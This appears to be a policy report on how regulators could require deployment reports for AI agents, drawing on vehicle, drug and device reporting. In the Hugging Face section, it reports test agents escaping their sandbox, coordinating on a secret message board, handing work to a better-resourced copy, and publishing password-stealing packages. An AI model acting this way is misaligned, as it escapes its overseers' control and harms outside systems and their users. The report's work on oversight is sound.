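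California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment does not require reports of hard braking by vehicles in service. This is a strange omission, because the DMV loses its most objective measure of driving when a company starts carrying customers.

The change to mileage reports may matter more than any of the new safety measures. Companies must now report miles for vehicles in service as well as in tests, and send the state copies of their federal crash reports. The DMV can therefore calculate crashes per mile for the fleets that the public uses. Makers of privately owned cars report total miles but don't have to identify each car, and they can leave out the time and place of each failure. A regulator of AI agents could make a similar concession for consumer products, where detailed records would reveal a lot about users.

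Companies also have a new reason to accumulate miles, because they must complete 50,000 test miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, before moving a vehicle to the next stage of testing or from testing into service. They can reach these totals most easily by driving in undemanding conditions, so analysts will need to know where the vehicles drove as well as how far.

Most of the monthly duties begin in late August 2026 at the earliest, 120 days after the rules take effect. It is too soon to know whether companies classify failures consistently.

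### Federal crash reports without miles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 under an order to named manufacturers and operators. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Companies must report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

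Without that half-minute window, a crash could be left out of the data if the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact. An incident rule for agents would need a similar provision, so that a company could not avoid reporting a wrong payment because an employee had pressed a button at the last moment.

The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from these reports alone. The counts also include only the crashes that companies learn about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, so it will look worse.

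NHTSA also found that some companies had labelled Level 2 systems, which a person must supervise, as automated driving systems, which don't need supervision, and vice versa. It has been working with them to correct the records. If car companies with engineers on staff can confuse these two categories, a travel company asked to choose one of five autonomy levels for its booking agent will need clear definitions and examples.

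NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report some crashes that they previously had to report within one, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. The longer deadline makes little difference to statistics, although it could delay the response to a dangerous fault.

FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported. This reduces double counting, but NHTSA can no longer compare two companies' accounts of the same crash. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the order's basic structure survived despite speculation that the government would repeal it.

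California has prepared for NHTSA to withdraw its crash-reporting order by incorporating the June 2025 version of the federal requirements into state rules. If that happened, companies would still have to send crash reports to the state.

### The penalty on Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet.

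Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within one day and again by the tenth day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement Cruise signed in September 2024, neither report mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in writing on 3 November, a month after the crash. The company had given NHTSA a video of the whole event before filing the first report, but anyone who relied on the written reports would have misunderstood what the car did.

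Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports a separate fine of $112,500 from the California Public Utilities Commission. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report and would pay another $500,000. Losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise more than any of these fines. California withdrew the company's licence for driverless cars, and Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024).

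Cruise reported the crash, so the total number of crashes was correct, but its report left out information about how the car behaved. A count of crashes would have missed this omission, which the regulator could find only by comparing the report's text with other evidence. Counts of agent incidents will have the same weakness if companies write their own descriptions and nobody checks a sample against the logs.

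The settlement also required Cruise to file a kind of deployment report. Every 90 days for two years, it had to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it operated in each zip code, how many miles they drove and whether a safety operator was on board. It also had to summarise major software updates, which would have let NHTSA check whether a new version drove worse than the last. The federal crash order requires none of this from companies with a clean record. Such data would be more useful if collected before a serious failure, when it might help a regulator foresee one. NHTSA had little time to learn whether Cruise's reports were useful, because General Motors stopped funding the company's robotaxi business in December 2024.

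### Periodic reports on medicines

Clinical trials of a new medicine usually involve a few thousand people under close supervision. After approval, millions may take it, including patients who are older, have other illnesses or use several medicines at once. A side effect that occurs in one person in 50,000 will probably appear only then.

Companies that sell medicines in the European Union send regulators periodic safety update reports. By default, these are due every six months for a new medicine's first two years on the market, then once a year for two years, and then every three years. Regulators can change the schedule for a particular medicine, and they exempt most generics from routine reports.

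The report assesses whether the medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. It covers new side effects, new studies, changes to the safety information for doctors, and any action a regulator has taken for safety reasons. It also estimates how many people have used the medicine, both since the last report and since the medicine was first approved. Where data exist, the company breaks these estimates down by age, sex, dose and region, and describes any use outside the approved purposes.

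European regulators often assess medicines with the same active substance together, even when different companies make them. A rare side effect might lead to only two reports to each of five companies, too few for any one of them to notice. The same approach would suit agents that run on the same model. If ten travel companies used booking agents built on one model, each might see a couple of unexplained double payments, and only a regulator with reports from all ten would have enough cases to suspect the model.

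### Estimating exposure from sales

A drug company knows how many packs it sold but rarely how many people took the drug. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and companies, explains what to report in its guideline *Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report* (2012). Under the guideline, companies should give the number of patients if they can, another measure such as prescriptions or days of treatment if they can't, and raw sales only as a last resort. They must explain their method in each case.

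Suppose a company sells 73 million tablets of a fictional blood pressure medicine in a year, and the recommended dose is two tablets a day. The usual estimate is:

73,000,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 365 = 100,000 patient-years

A patient-year is one person taking the medicine for a year. If doctors report 50 cases of liver injury over 100,000 patient-years, the rate is 0.50 per 1,000 patient-years. But some patients take a lower dose, and some tablets are never taken. The table shows how much this affects the rate.

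| What patients actually did | Patient-years | Liver injuries per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Took two tablets a day and used every tablet | 100,000 | 0.50 |
| Took 1.5 a day on average and used every tablet | 133,000 | 0.38 |
| Took two a day and left 20% unused | 80,000 | 0.63 |
| Took 1.5 a day on average and left 20% unused | 107,000 | 0.47 |

The true rate could be a quarter higher or lower than the company's figure, even before allowing for injuries that doctors never reported. The two errors nearly cancel out in the last row, but a company can't assume that they will.

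The estimate is still useful if the company declares its method and keeps to it. If patients leave a fifth of their tablets unused every year, the rate is too low by the same proportion every year, and a doubling will still be visible. The estimate becomes misleading when an assumption behind it stops being true and nobody adjusts the calculation. If doctors began to prescribe one tablet a day instead of two, the same sales would represent twice as many patients, but a company that still divided by two would report no change in exposure.

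Patient-years also don't show how many people took the medicine. The 100,000 patient-years could be 100,000 people who took it all year or about 1.2 million who each took it for 30 days. If the liver injury usually appears in the first week, the second group would probably have far more injuries, because many more people started the medicine.

A developer would make a similar calculation if it had to estimate agent runs from model calls. The fictional booking agent makes seven calls per run, so seven million calls would suggest one million runs. If a new model finished the job in five calls, seven million calls would mean 1.4 million runs. A developer that still divided by seven would understate exposure by almost 30%, and the incident rate would appear to rise even if the true rate had not changed. The report should therefore state the number of calls per run and how the developer arrived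 at it.

### Medical devices

Sales are an even weaker guide to how much devices are used, because one device may be used on one patient or thousands. If a company sells 200 hospital scanners and each examines 20 patients a day for 250 days a year, the scanners perform a million examinations a year. A company that sells 100,000 disposable syringes has sold far more devices, but each is used only once.

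Article 86 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires makers of all but the lowest-risk devices to prepare periodic safety update reports that include the volume of sales and an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population using the device. The reports must also state, "where practicable", how often people use the device. For the riskiest devices and for implants, the maker submits the report to a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before they go on sale.

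An agent is more like a scanner, which is used on many patients, than a syringe, which is used once, because one account with a developer can serve thousands of customers. Requiring frequency of use only "where practicable" makes sense for a wheelchair, which keeps no record of its journeys. An agent's software normally logs each run, so a law on agents could require frequency of use from whichever company holds the logs and accept an estimate only if nobody has them.

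### Revising the form

California collected disengagement reports for more than a decade before it replaced them. Federal regulators have amended their crash order three times in four years. For drugs, the 2012 guideline shifted the report from long lists of individual cases towards an overall judgement of benefit and risk. A form for AI agents would probably need revision sooner. Congress or a state legislature could put the duty to report in the statute and let the regulator update the form's fields, with public comment, as agents change.

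Any revision to reporting requirements can break the trend that made the data worth collecting. California's last published disengagement reports end in November 2025, and the new monthly reports started about nine months later at the earliest. The new count of system failures covers a narrower set of events, so nobody can combine the two series to see whether test vehicles became more reliable. Having companies report both for a year would have shown how the old figures relate to the new ones. For agents, whose models may be obsolete within a year, even six months of overlap would help.

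## Deciding who must report and what to count

A law on deployment reports should settle who must file and what counts as an agent before the first filing, because changing either later would make all new figures hard to compare with earlier ones. A regulator can add or drop a field on the form later without affecting the other figures.

### Which products count as agents

Requiring reports only for products sold as "agents" would be the simplest rule, but companies define the word differently, and the rule would give every seller a reason to call its product an "assistant" instead. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares leading firms' definitions. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that anyone who has used a customer service chatbot already knows a rudimentary agent. CSIS also warns that some sellers may market basic automation as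 an "agent", while others may market powerful systems as simple assistants to avoid scrutiny.

Under a capability test, a product counts if it can act without a person's approval. Staufer and colleagues used a version of this test to choose products for their index. An agent had to complete at least three tool calls by itself from a general instruction, and it had to be able to change things on a computer. They also left out specialised products such as GitHub Copilot, which only writes code. A law with the same exclusion would exempt the fictional booking agent.

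A capability test also covers what a product could do at its least restrictive setting. HubSpot customers who approve every action their agents take would still have to report, because the agents can run without approval.

Under a permission test, a product counts if the deployer lets it change something outside the model, such as a payment, a booking, a file or a customer's record. This test comes closest to measuring possible harm, and a company can answer it by checking its own settings. CSIS recommends that US defence agencies keep a similar record of what each system may start by itself and what needs approval. It also recommends that they record which human routines a system disrupts. That information may help someone buying a single system, but a regulator couldn't add up the answers.

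The table applies the tests to some fictional products.

| Product | Label | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help-page chatbot sold as an "agent" | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Chatbot that searches the web and summarises the results | Usually excluded | Depends on whether searching counts as acting | Excluded |
| Payroll script with no AI model, sold as an "AI agent" | Included | Included, unless the law requires a model | Included, unless the law requires a model |
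| The booking agent, sold as a "travel assistant" | Excluded | Included | Included |
| The same booking agent when an employee approves every change | Excluded | Included, because the software can run without approval | Included, because the agent still makes the changes |

The permission test is the best way to decide which systems count, provided the law covers only those in which an AI model chooses the steps. Otherwise every payroll script and standing order would count. For agents that only read data, the report could be a single figure, the number of runs. These agents can still do harm, since their search terms can carry a customer's details out of the company, but a full report on each one would take more work than the information would be worth.

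An agent with an unrestricted web browser should count as able to change things, regardless of its instructions, because almost any website may have a button that buys or deletes something. Since a company can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon, the law should cover any agent that had such permission on even one day of the reporting period.

### Choosing a unit

Suppose the fictional booking agent makes 40 million runs in a year. Most are short checks that the travel company's software starts automatically to see whether a fare or flight time has changed. The average run lasts two minutes, much of it spent waiting for airlines' systems. The agent's activity that year looks very different when measured in units other than runs.

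| Unit | The fictional booking agent's year | What can distort the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | One agent may make ten runs or 40 million |
| Copies running at once | Between 12 and 400 | The result depends on the moment of counting |
| Runs | 40 million | Companies may divide the same task differently |
| Actions | 100 million, of which 2 million changed something | One tool call may make many changes |
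| Hours | 1.3 million | A faster model does the same work in fewer hours |
| Tokens | 400 billion | A wordier model uses more tokens for the same task |

The number of agents is the weakest unit because software can start copies in seconds. Suppose a corporate customer asks the fictional company to book a conference for 300 people. Its software starts 300 copies of the agent, one for each traveller, and finishes in two minutes. A competitor gives the same job to one copy, which takes ten hours. Both companies make the same bookings and could make the same mistakes, but the first would report 300 agents and the second only one.

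In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in one test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Any of these figures could honestly be reported as the number of agents involved. One agent also passed its work to a new one with more computing power when its own budget ran low. These would count as two agents, even though the second continued the first one's work.

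A list of agents is still useful, because an inspector needs to know what there is to inspect. The list should have one entry for each combination of model, tools, permissions and purpose. The fictional booking agent would be one entry, however many copies are running, and the company would report the number of runs beside it.

The law has to say where a run ends so that run counts are comparable. A pause for approval shouldn't end a run, and any copies the agent starts to help with the task should belong to the same run. Each automatic fare check would count as a run, but the company should report those separately from customers' requests. Otherwise it could raise its run count, and lower its apparent incident rate, by checking fares more often.

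Actions are harder to inflate by accident, and those that change something are the best second measure. Their weakness is that one tool call can cancel a single booking or 500. The total also depends on who is counting. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. OpenAI's logs presumably contain many more, since the agents had also operated inside OpenAI's own network.

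Hours are a better measure of exposure for people than for software. If a new model halves the time per run, the fictional company's hours fall from 1.3 million to about 670,000, and the same number of wrong bookings gives twice the rate per hour. Hours are still worth collecting for agents that work for days on one task, which would otherwise count as a single run. Token counts are easy to obtain because developers charge by the token, but they measure the amount of computation better than exposure.

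The form should also include the peak number of copies, because it shows how fast an error could spread. With 400 copies each finishing a run every two minutes, the fictional company completes 12,000 runs an hour, so a bad update could affect thousands of customers before an employee noticed.

### Counting each run once

The developer, the platform and the deployer all take part in each of the booking agent's runs. If all three report the same 40 million runs, the national total would be 120 million. With 4,000 wrong bookings, the true rate is 100 per million runs, but the published rate would be 33, and the agent would look three times as safe as it is.

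Dividing the total by three wouldn't correct the overcount, because many companies fill more than one role. Suppose three agents make 40 million runs each. Three companies report the first agent's runs, two report the second's, and only the developer reports the third's, because it fills all three roles itself. The reports add up to 240 million runs. The true total is 120 million, but dividing by three gives 80 million.

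#### One designated reporter

The law could instead make one company responsible for each run. Developers would be the easiest to supervise because there are few of them. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. But the developer in the fictional case would see about 140 million model calls, one before each of the 100 million actions and one to end each run, and could not reliably group them into runs.

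The deployer is the better choice because it knows the most about permissions and results. However, there would be many filers, and many of them would be small companies with no one to write the necessary software. A platform that hosts agents could file for all its customers, as a payroll company files tax forms for employers.

Under this arrangement, the deployer and the platform may each assume that the other has filed. The booking agent's 40 million runs would then go unreported instead of being counted three times. The law should therefore hold the deployer responsible for filing until a platform agrees in writing to file for it.

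#### Shared identifiers

Alternatively, all three companies could report, and the regulator could remove the duplicates. It would issue an identification number for each set-up, and the fictional travel company's software would attach that number to every model call. The deployer would then report 40 million runs, the platform 40 million runs and the developer 140 million calls, all under the same identification number, so the regulator would add only 40 million runs to the national total.

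The main advantage is that the regulator could also find agents whose deployers had not filed, because the developer would report calls under a number that matched no deployment report. However, developers and platforms would have to agree on a technical format, and some calls would arrive with a missing or wrong number. The regulator couldn't tell whether it had already counted the runs those calls belonged to.

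Totals for each set-up are enough to prevent double counting, and they reveal much less about people than a separate identifier for every run would. Separate identifiers would allow more exact matching, but the regulator would receive 120 million entries for one travel company and might be able to track individual customers.

Some runs that look like duplicates are separate. If the fictional booking agent sends a hotel chain's agent a request to find a room, two deployers are each running an agent with its own permissions, and either agent could make a mistake. Both runs should count, but the hotel's run should be marked as started by another agent so that analysts can exclude it when counting the tasks customers requested.

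A law could start by requiring only deployers to report, since that needs no new technology. The form should still include the set-up number from the first year, to avoid the matching problem in the federal AI inventory. Developers could begin to report calls under the same numbers once their systems can record them.

### Setting a threshold

A law that covered every user of an agent would require a report from a plumber who uses one to answer emails. Most AI laws avoid this with thresholds based on the computing power used in training, on revenue or, as in California's SB 53, on both. A reporting law could also use the number of agent runs or the sector. The table applies one version of each threshold to four fictional companies.

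| Fictional company | Revenue above £500 million | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | More than 10 million runs a year | Works in finance or health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company with £60 million in revenue and 40 million runs | Missed | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Private bank with £90 million in revenue, whose agent makes 2,000 large transfers a year | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |
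| Supermarket chain with £20 billion in revenue, whose agent drafts 30,000 replies a year | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| AI developer with no sales and 5 million internal runs | Missed | Covered | Missed | Missed |

Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue threshold would cover only the supermarket, whose agent is the least worrying of the four. It would miss the developer, which may have raised billions from investors without selling anything.

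Training compute is a sensible measure for deciding which developers must report, but it doesn't work for deployers, because they don't train models. It may also become a poor guide for developers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, which the legal research organisation LawAI published with recommendations for California, notes that public data do not show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI also expects more efficient training to produce models that fall below that threshold but are more capable than today's best. It would therefore place the duty to report incidents on the developer and apply it to all the developer's models. This approach would also suit deployment reports, because a developer could not remove an agent from the count by switching it to a smaller model.

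A threshold based on runs reflects exposure best, but it misses the bank, where a single wrong transfer could cost more than a year of wrong hotel bookings. Companies would also have to count their runs before knowing whether they must report them. A sector list covers the bank but misses the travel company, much as the EU AI Act does.

A combination would work better. A deployer could have to file if its agents take more than a million actions a year that change something, or if any agent is allowed to do something on a short list without approval, such as transferring more than £10,000 or altering a medical record. Developers above the compute threshold would file in any case. This would cover the travel company, the bank and the AI developer, and leave out the supermarket. The regulator would have to adjust the numbers after a trial. It should also add up the actions of all companies in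 a group, so that companies can't avoid the duty by creating subsidiaries.

A threshold can also reduce a duty instead of removing it. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly describes a less stringent transparency report for developers with less than $500 million in revenue. A smaller deployer could similarly file one page listing its number of set-ups, number of runs and highest spending limit.

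### Open-weight models and foreign suppliers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run these open-weight models on their own machines. According to SC Media, when Hugging Face was investigating the July attack, the safety guardrails of commercial models limited its analysis of the attackers' commands, so it ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Z.ai would have had no model calls to count, so only Hugging Face could have reported those runs.

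The case also shows that companies have good reasons to run models privately. Hugging Face said that doing so kept the attackers' data and stolen credentials within its systems. A law should not treat private hosting as a sign of evasion, but only a reporting duty on deployers would cover privately hosted models.

Even then, the figures would exclude people who run agents on a laptop at home, and criminals wouldn't file. Deployment reports can measure lawful use by organisations, but if a regulator published the total as the number of all agent runs in the country, that number would be wrong by an unknown amount.

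Foreign developers are easier to deal with if the deployer is in the UK. A UK regulator may struggle to fine a developer with no office or assets in the country, but it can require the fictional travel company to name the model it uses and report the runs. A foreign deployer with UK customers is harder to deal with. The law could make reporting a condition of doing business in the UK, but a small website abroad may ignore it without much risk.

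Companies that operate in several countries also need a rule for which country counts a run. The customer may live in France, the travel company may be in Manchester and the hotel in Lisbon, and three regulators could each add the same booking to their totals. The simplest rule is to assign each run to the country where the customer lives, or to the deployer's country if there is no customer. Regulators could then share information with each other. LawAI points out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act already lets European authorities do this with their US counterparts, and a similar provision could cover deployment reports.

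### Internal deployment and the Hugging Face incident

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the systems a developer uses internally can be riskier than its products. Developers often use internal versions with fewer safeguards, and may let them change the company's code or start training other models. Customers, researchers and journalists notice when a released product goes wrong, but a regulator learns about an internal system only if the company reveals it. Because Kwon and Casper studied legal texts rather than companies' records, their paper identifies gaps in the rules but doesn't measure how often internal agents cause harm.

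A real case came six months later, when Hugging Face was attacked over the weekend of 11 July 2026. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI identified its own agents as the source five days later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

A reporting rule limited to released products would have missed these agents. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, when the incident was already under way, so the rule would have covered customers' use of Sol from that day. It would not have covered OpenAI's test or the unreleased model, which was mainly responsible for the break-in and which OpenAI says it never meant to release. OpenAI could have filed a complete and accurate July report without mentioning any of the tens of thousands of agents in the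 test.

Adding "internal deployment" to the rule might not be enough. Kwon and Casper distinguish deployment from development, when a company has not yet put a tool to work. OpenAI could argue that agents under test are still in development. A rule that covered only agents with internet access would also fail, because OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet.

#### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

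Arnold and Llerena conclude that state incident-reporting laws arguably did not require a report. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, although New York's law had not yet taken effect. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from an injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

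The California law probably does not expressly exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it does. The exclusion applies to tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skills. The greater obstacle to applying the law is the requirement to show an increased risk of catastrophe, which a company can hardly judge before someone has investigated.

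OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. LawAI considers a duty to report more plausible because OpenAI released Sol, which was involved in the attack, during the incident. On that argument, an identical attack by the unreleased model alone might not have required a report. LawAI adds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

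Regulators therefore don't know how common such events are. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Other developers' models may have escaped too. In October the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. It was also asking developers and their testing partners what safeguards had been in place at the time.

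#### A rule that would cover tests

The definition is further complicated when an outside organisation tests an unreleased model, because the model is then used beyond the company that made it. The safest rule would cover every run in which a model can use tools, whoever starts it and whether or not the model is on sale. The developer would report all runs of its unreleased models, including runs by outside testers, so that two organisations don't count the same test.

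The form would need separate lines for ordinary work, tests and training. Developers train agents by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, and those runs may far outnumber the ones customers start. A single total would hide any change in ordinary work or tests. For training, a range such as "100 million to 1 billion runs" would probably be precise enough.

Developers already send California summaries of the risks of internal use, and they may object to reporting more. LawAI points out that the state receives only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can limit what officials learn by assessing its risks less thoroughly. A developer that must report its number of runs gains nothing by looking less closely, because the number stays the same.

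## Choosing the data fields, with a completed example

A regulator writing the first deployment report for AI agents would have no complete form to copy. The three closest models each cover part of what it needs: the "agent card" from academic research, a list of data points for governments, and a set of exposure indicators from a company that certifies agents.

### What the published proposals would collect

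Chan and colleagues propose attaching the agent card to the identifier that an agent shows to the services it uses. The card describes the underlying model, the particular agent, and the people and companies behind it. Its entries include the agent's tools and permissions, its sector, how many people it can directly affect and how severely, and how easily a person can oversee it. If someone reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the card to find the deployer and ask it to shut the agent down. But the card, like a product register, contains no running totals.

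*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) deals mainly with totals. It argues that governments should link data on the use of AI to data on incidents, and it lists data points to request from whichever company usually holds them. The company that hosts a model would report its number of users, how much the model is used in each industry and region, and its minutes of downtime. The company that builds an application would report what people use it for and how much it relies on tools such as a web browser. The paper also gives a drawback for most items. For example, data on use by industry could show competitors gaps in the market, and a duty to report misuse may lead companies to look for it less. The list covers language-based AI in general, so it has no fields for spending limits or human approval.

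The third proposal is about how much damage an agent could do. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* suggests indicators such as:

- the number and type of financial actions an agent can start
- the largest value and highest speed of its transactions
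- the records it can read and the outside parties it can contact
- the systems and suppliers it depends on
- the number of institutions that share a model or platform
- the time needed to detect, contain and reverse an error.

AIUC describes an assurance business, although "underwriting" suggests insurance. It develops a private standard for agents, tests them and issues certificates. It discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, which is a reason to discount its case for independent reviews. The exposure indicators are less suspect, because a bank can look up most of them in its own settings without buying a certificate. The exception is the number of institutions that share a model, which only a regulator with all the reports could work out.

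### Compulsory and optional fields

The debate over which fields to make mandatory has mostly concerned incident reports. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what companies should report when someone attacks an agent. They leave open which information should be mandatory and which optional, and warn that too much paperwork could itself cause failures.

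*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares three incident templates. The European Commission's template requires little information about causes at first and leaves the root cause for a final report. The CSET and OECD templates are meant to capture causes from the start. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that facts that are hard to establish early, such as the number of users harmed, may work better as optional fields or in a later report.

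That problem is smaller for deployment reports. An incident report may be due within days, before anyone knows the full harm. A yearly report covers a period that has ended, and software has already logged the runs. The core fields can therefore be compulsory, provided companies can mark each figure as measured, estimated or unknown. Sidhu and colleagues mention similar labels for uncertain dates. An honest "unknown" can be useful, because if a bank doesn't know how often its staff refuse an agent's requests, an inspector has a good reason to visit.

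Requiring fewer fields for low-risk agents would be a better way to reduce companies' work than making fields optional, which would introduce the selection bias that Stein and colleagues warn of in voluntary reporting. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that the amount of information should rise with the risk.

The UK might be able to try out the core fields before passing a new law. Stein and colleagues point to the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys. A survey under the Act would produce national statistics, but a safety regulator would probably need its own powers to act on individual answers.

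### A candidate form

The first table lists core fields for every agent the law covers. "New" marks a field or definition that does not come from the published proposals.

| Core field | What the company enters | Best-placed reporter | Decision served | How the figure could mislead | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filer and model | Legal name, parent company, set-up number, model name and version | Deployer | Recalls; reliance on one model | The company names the product it bought instead of the model inside it | Chan and colleagues; set-up number new |
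| Runs | Number in the year by model and by who or what started them; peak number of copies | Deployer, or the platform that hosts the agent | Whether harm is rising faster than use | The company splits one task into several runs | New; Stein and colleagues propose volume of model use |
| Actions | Number that only read and number that change something | Deployer or hosting platform | Whether harm is rising faster than use | The company combines many changes in one tool call | New |
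| Sector and purpose | One industry code and one purpose from a fixed list | Deployer | Inspections | The company chooses the least alarming purpose that fits | Chan and colleagues; Stein and colleagues |
| Permissions | Whether the agent may read, write, spend, run code or control equipment, and how often it did | Deployer | Inspections | The company lists an unrestricted browser as "read" | Chan and colleagues; allowed and actual use from Pustozerova and colleagues |
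| Irreversible actions | Number, and share of the actions that change something | Deployer | Inspections | The company treats every payment as refundable | Count new; AIUC includes reversibility in its definition of autonomy |
| Autonomy level | Level from 1 to 5, and share of changes that waited for a person | Deployer | Inspections; whether a rule worked | An approval limit is so high that no payment reaches it | Scale new; the split between design and practice from Pustozerova and colleagues |
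| Approval and intervention | Requests, percentage approved and median seconds to decide; runs that people stopped; runs in which the agent paused to ask | Deployer or hosting platform | Whether a rule worked | People approve without reading | New; Anthropic has published similar measures |
| People | Number of users and number of people affected | Deployer | Recalls | The company counts accounts instead of people | Chan and colleagues; Stein and colleagues |
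| Incidents | Number with separate causes, and number of people harmed | Deployer | Whether to step in | A company that looks less carefully finds fewer | Stein and colleagues; AIUC; counting by cause new |

The deployer is nearly always the best-placed reporter. For internal deployment, that is the developer itself.

A second tier would cover agents that could do serious damage quickly. It could apply to any agent that has a permission on the short list suggested for the filing threshold, such as making large transfers without approval, or that is allowed to control equipment without approval. It could also cover agents that make more than 10 million payments a year, because small payments add up. None of these thresholds comes from the published proposals.

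| Extra field | What the company enters | Best-placed reporter | Decision served | How the figure could mislead | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transaction | Highest single payment without approval, and highest total per hour, in pounds | Deployer | Inspections | The agent splits one large payment into several small ones | AIUC |
| Time to stop | Minutes from the order to stop until the last action by any copy, measured in a drill | Deployer, with the hosting platform | Inspections; recalls | The company holds the drill at a quiet hour | AIUC; drill new |
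| Shared models and tools | Names of the models and services without which the agent stops, and whether the company has tested a replacement | Deployer | Reliance on one model | Two suppliers with different names both use the same model | Chan and colleagues; AIUC |
| Contact with other agents | Number of runs with contact, and number of outside organisations | Deployer | Inspections after a fault spreads | The company can't tell that the other party is an agent | Chan and colleagues; count new |

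Stopping an agent may take longer than its deployer expects. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent can start further agents, and that methods for detecting this are lacking. If an employee at the fictional travel company shuts down the booking agent but misses a copy it started to handle refunds, that copy will keep issuing refunds. This field should therefore record the time until the last copy has stopped.

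The permissions field separates what an agent may do from what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. A company that finds an unused permission while filling in the form can remove it the same day, which would make the agent safer before a regulator reviews the data.

### Autonomy levels

The five-level scales of the UK regulators' forum and the AI Agent Index describe how a person and an agent share the work. They are good for discussing products, but two employees of the same company could honestly put the booking agent on different levels. A compulsory form needs a scale based on facts a company can look up, such as which changes a person must approve, so the scale below is new.

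| Level | What waits for a person | Fictional example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything: the agent reads and drafts, and a person makes each change | The agent suggests flights and an employee books them |
| 2 | Every change: the agent makes it once a person approves | An employee approves each hold, booking and email |
| 3 | Some changes, such as payments above a limit | The booking agent with its £1,000 limit |
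| 4 | No changes, but a person starts every run | The agent rebooks a cancelled flight at any price when a customer asks |
| 5 | No changes, and runs can start without a person | The agent watches fares and buys when they fall |

A company could meet the definition of level 3 by setting its approval limit at £1 million, so the form also requires the share of changes that actually waited for a person's approval. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly distinguish the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy an agent exercises, and add that autonomy may differ between types of action. The booking agent, for instance, needs approval for a £1,200 payment but never for an email.

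AIUC defines autonomy more broadly, as the degree to which a system can act without real-time approval, considering the range, duration, reversibility and possible consequences of its actions. This definition makes sense when a bank reviews one agent in depth. But a single score for all of these would be hard to interpret on a form, because a higher score could mean either fewer approvals or riskier work.

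A level also partly reflects the product's default settings. Claude Code requires approval of every action unless the user changes this. Anthropic therefore cautions that the rise in automatic approval among experienced users may be partly due to people adjusting the product to their preferences. Companies should mark whether they chose their approval settings or kept the defaults. If most kept the defaults, a regulator could increase supervision across the market by persuading a few developers to ship stricter ones.

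### Measures of human approval

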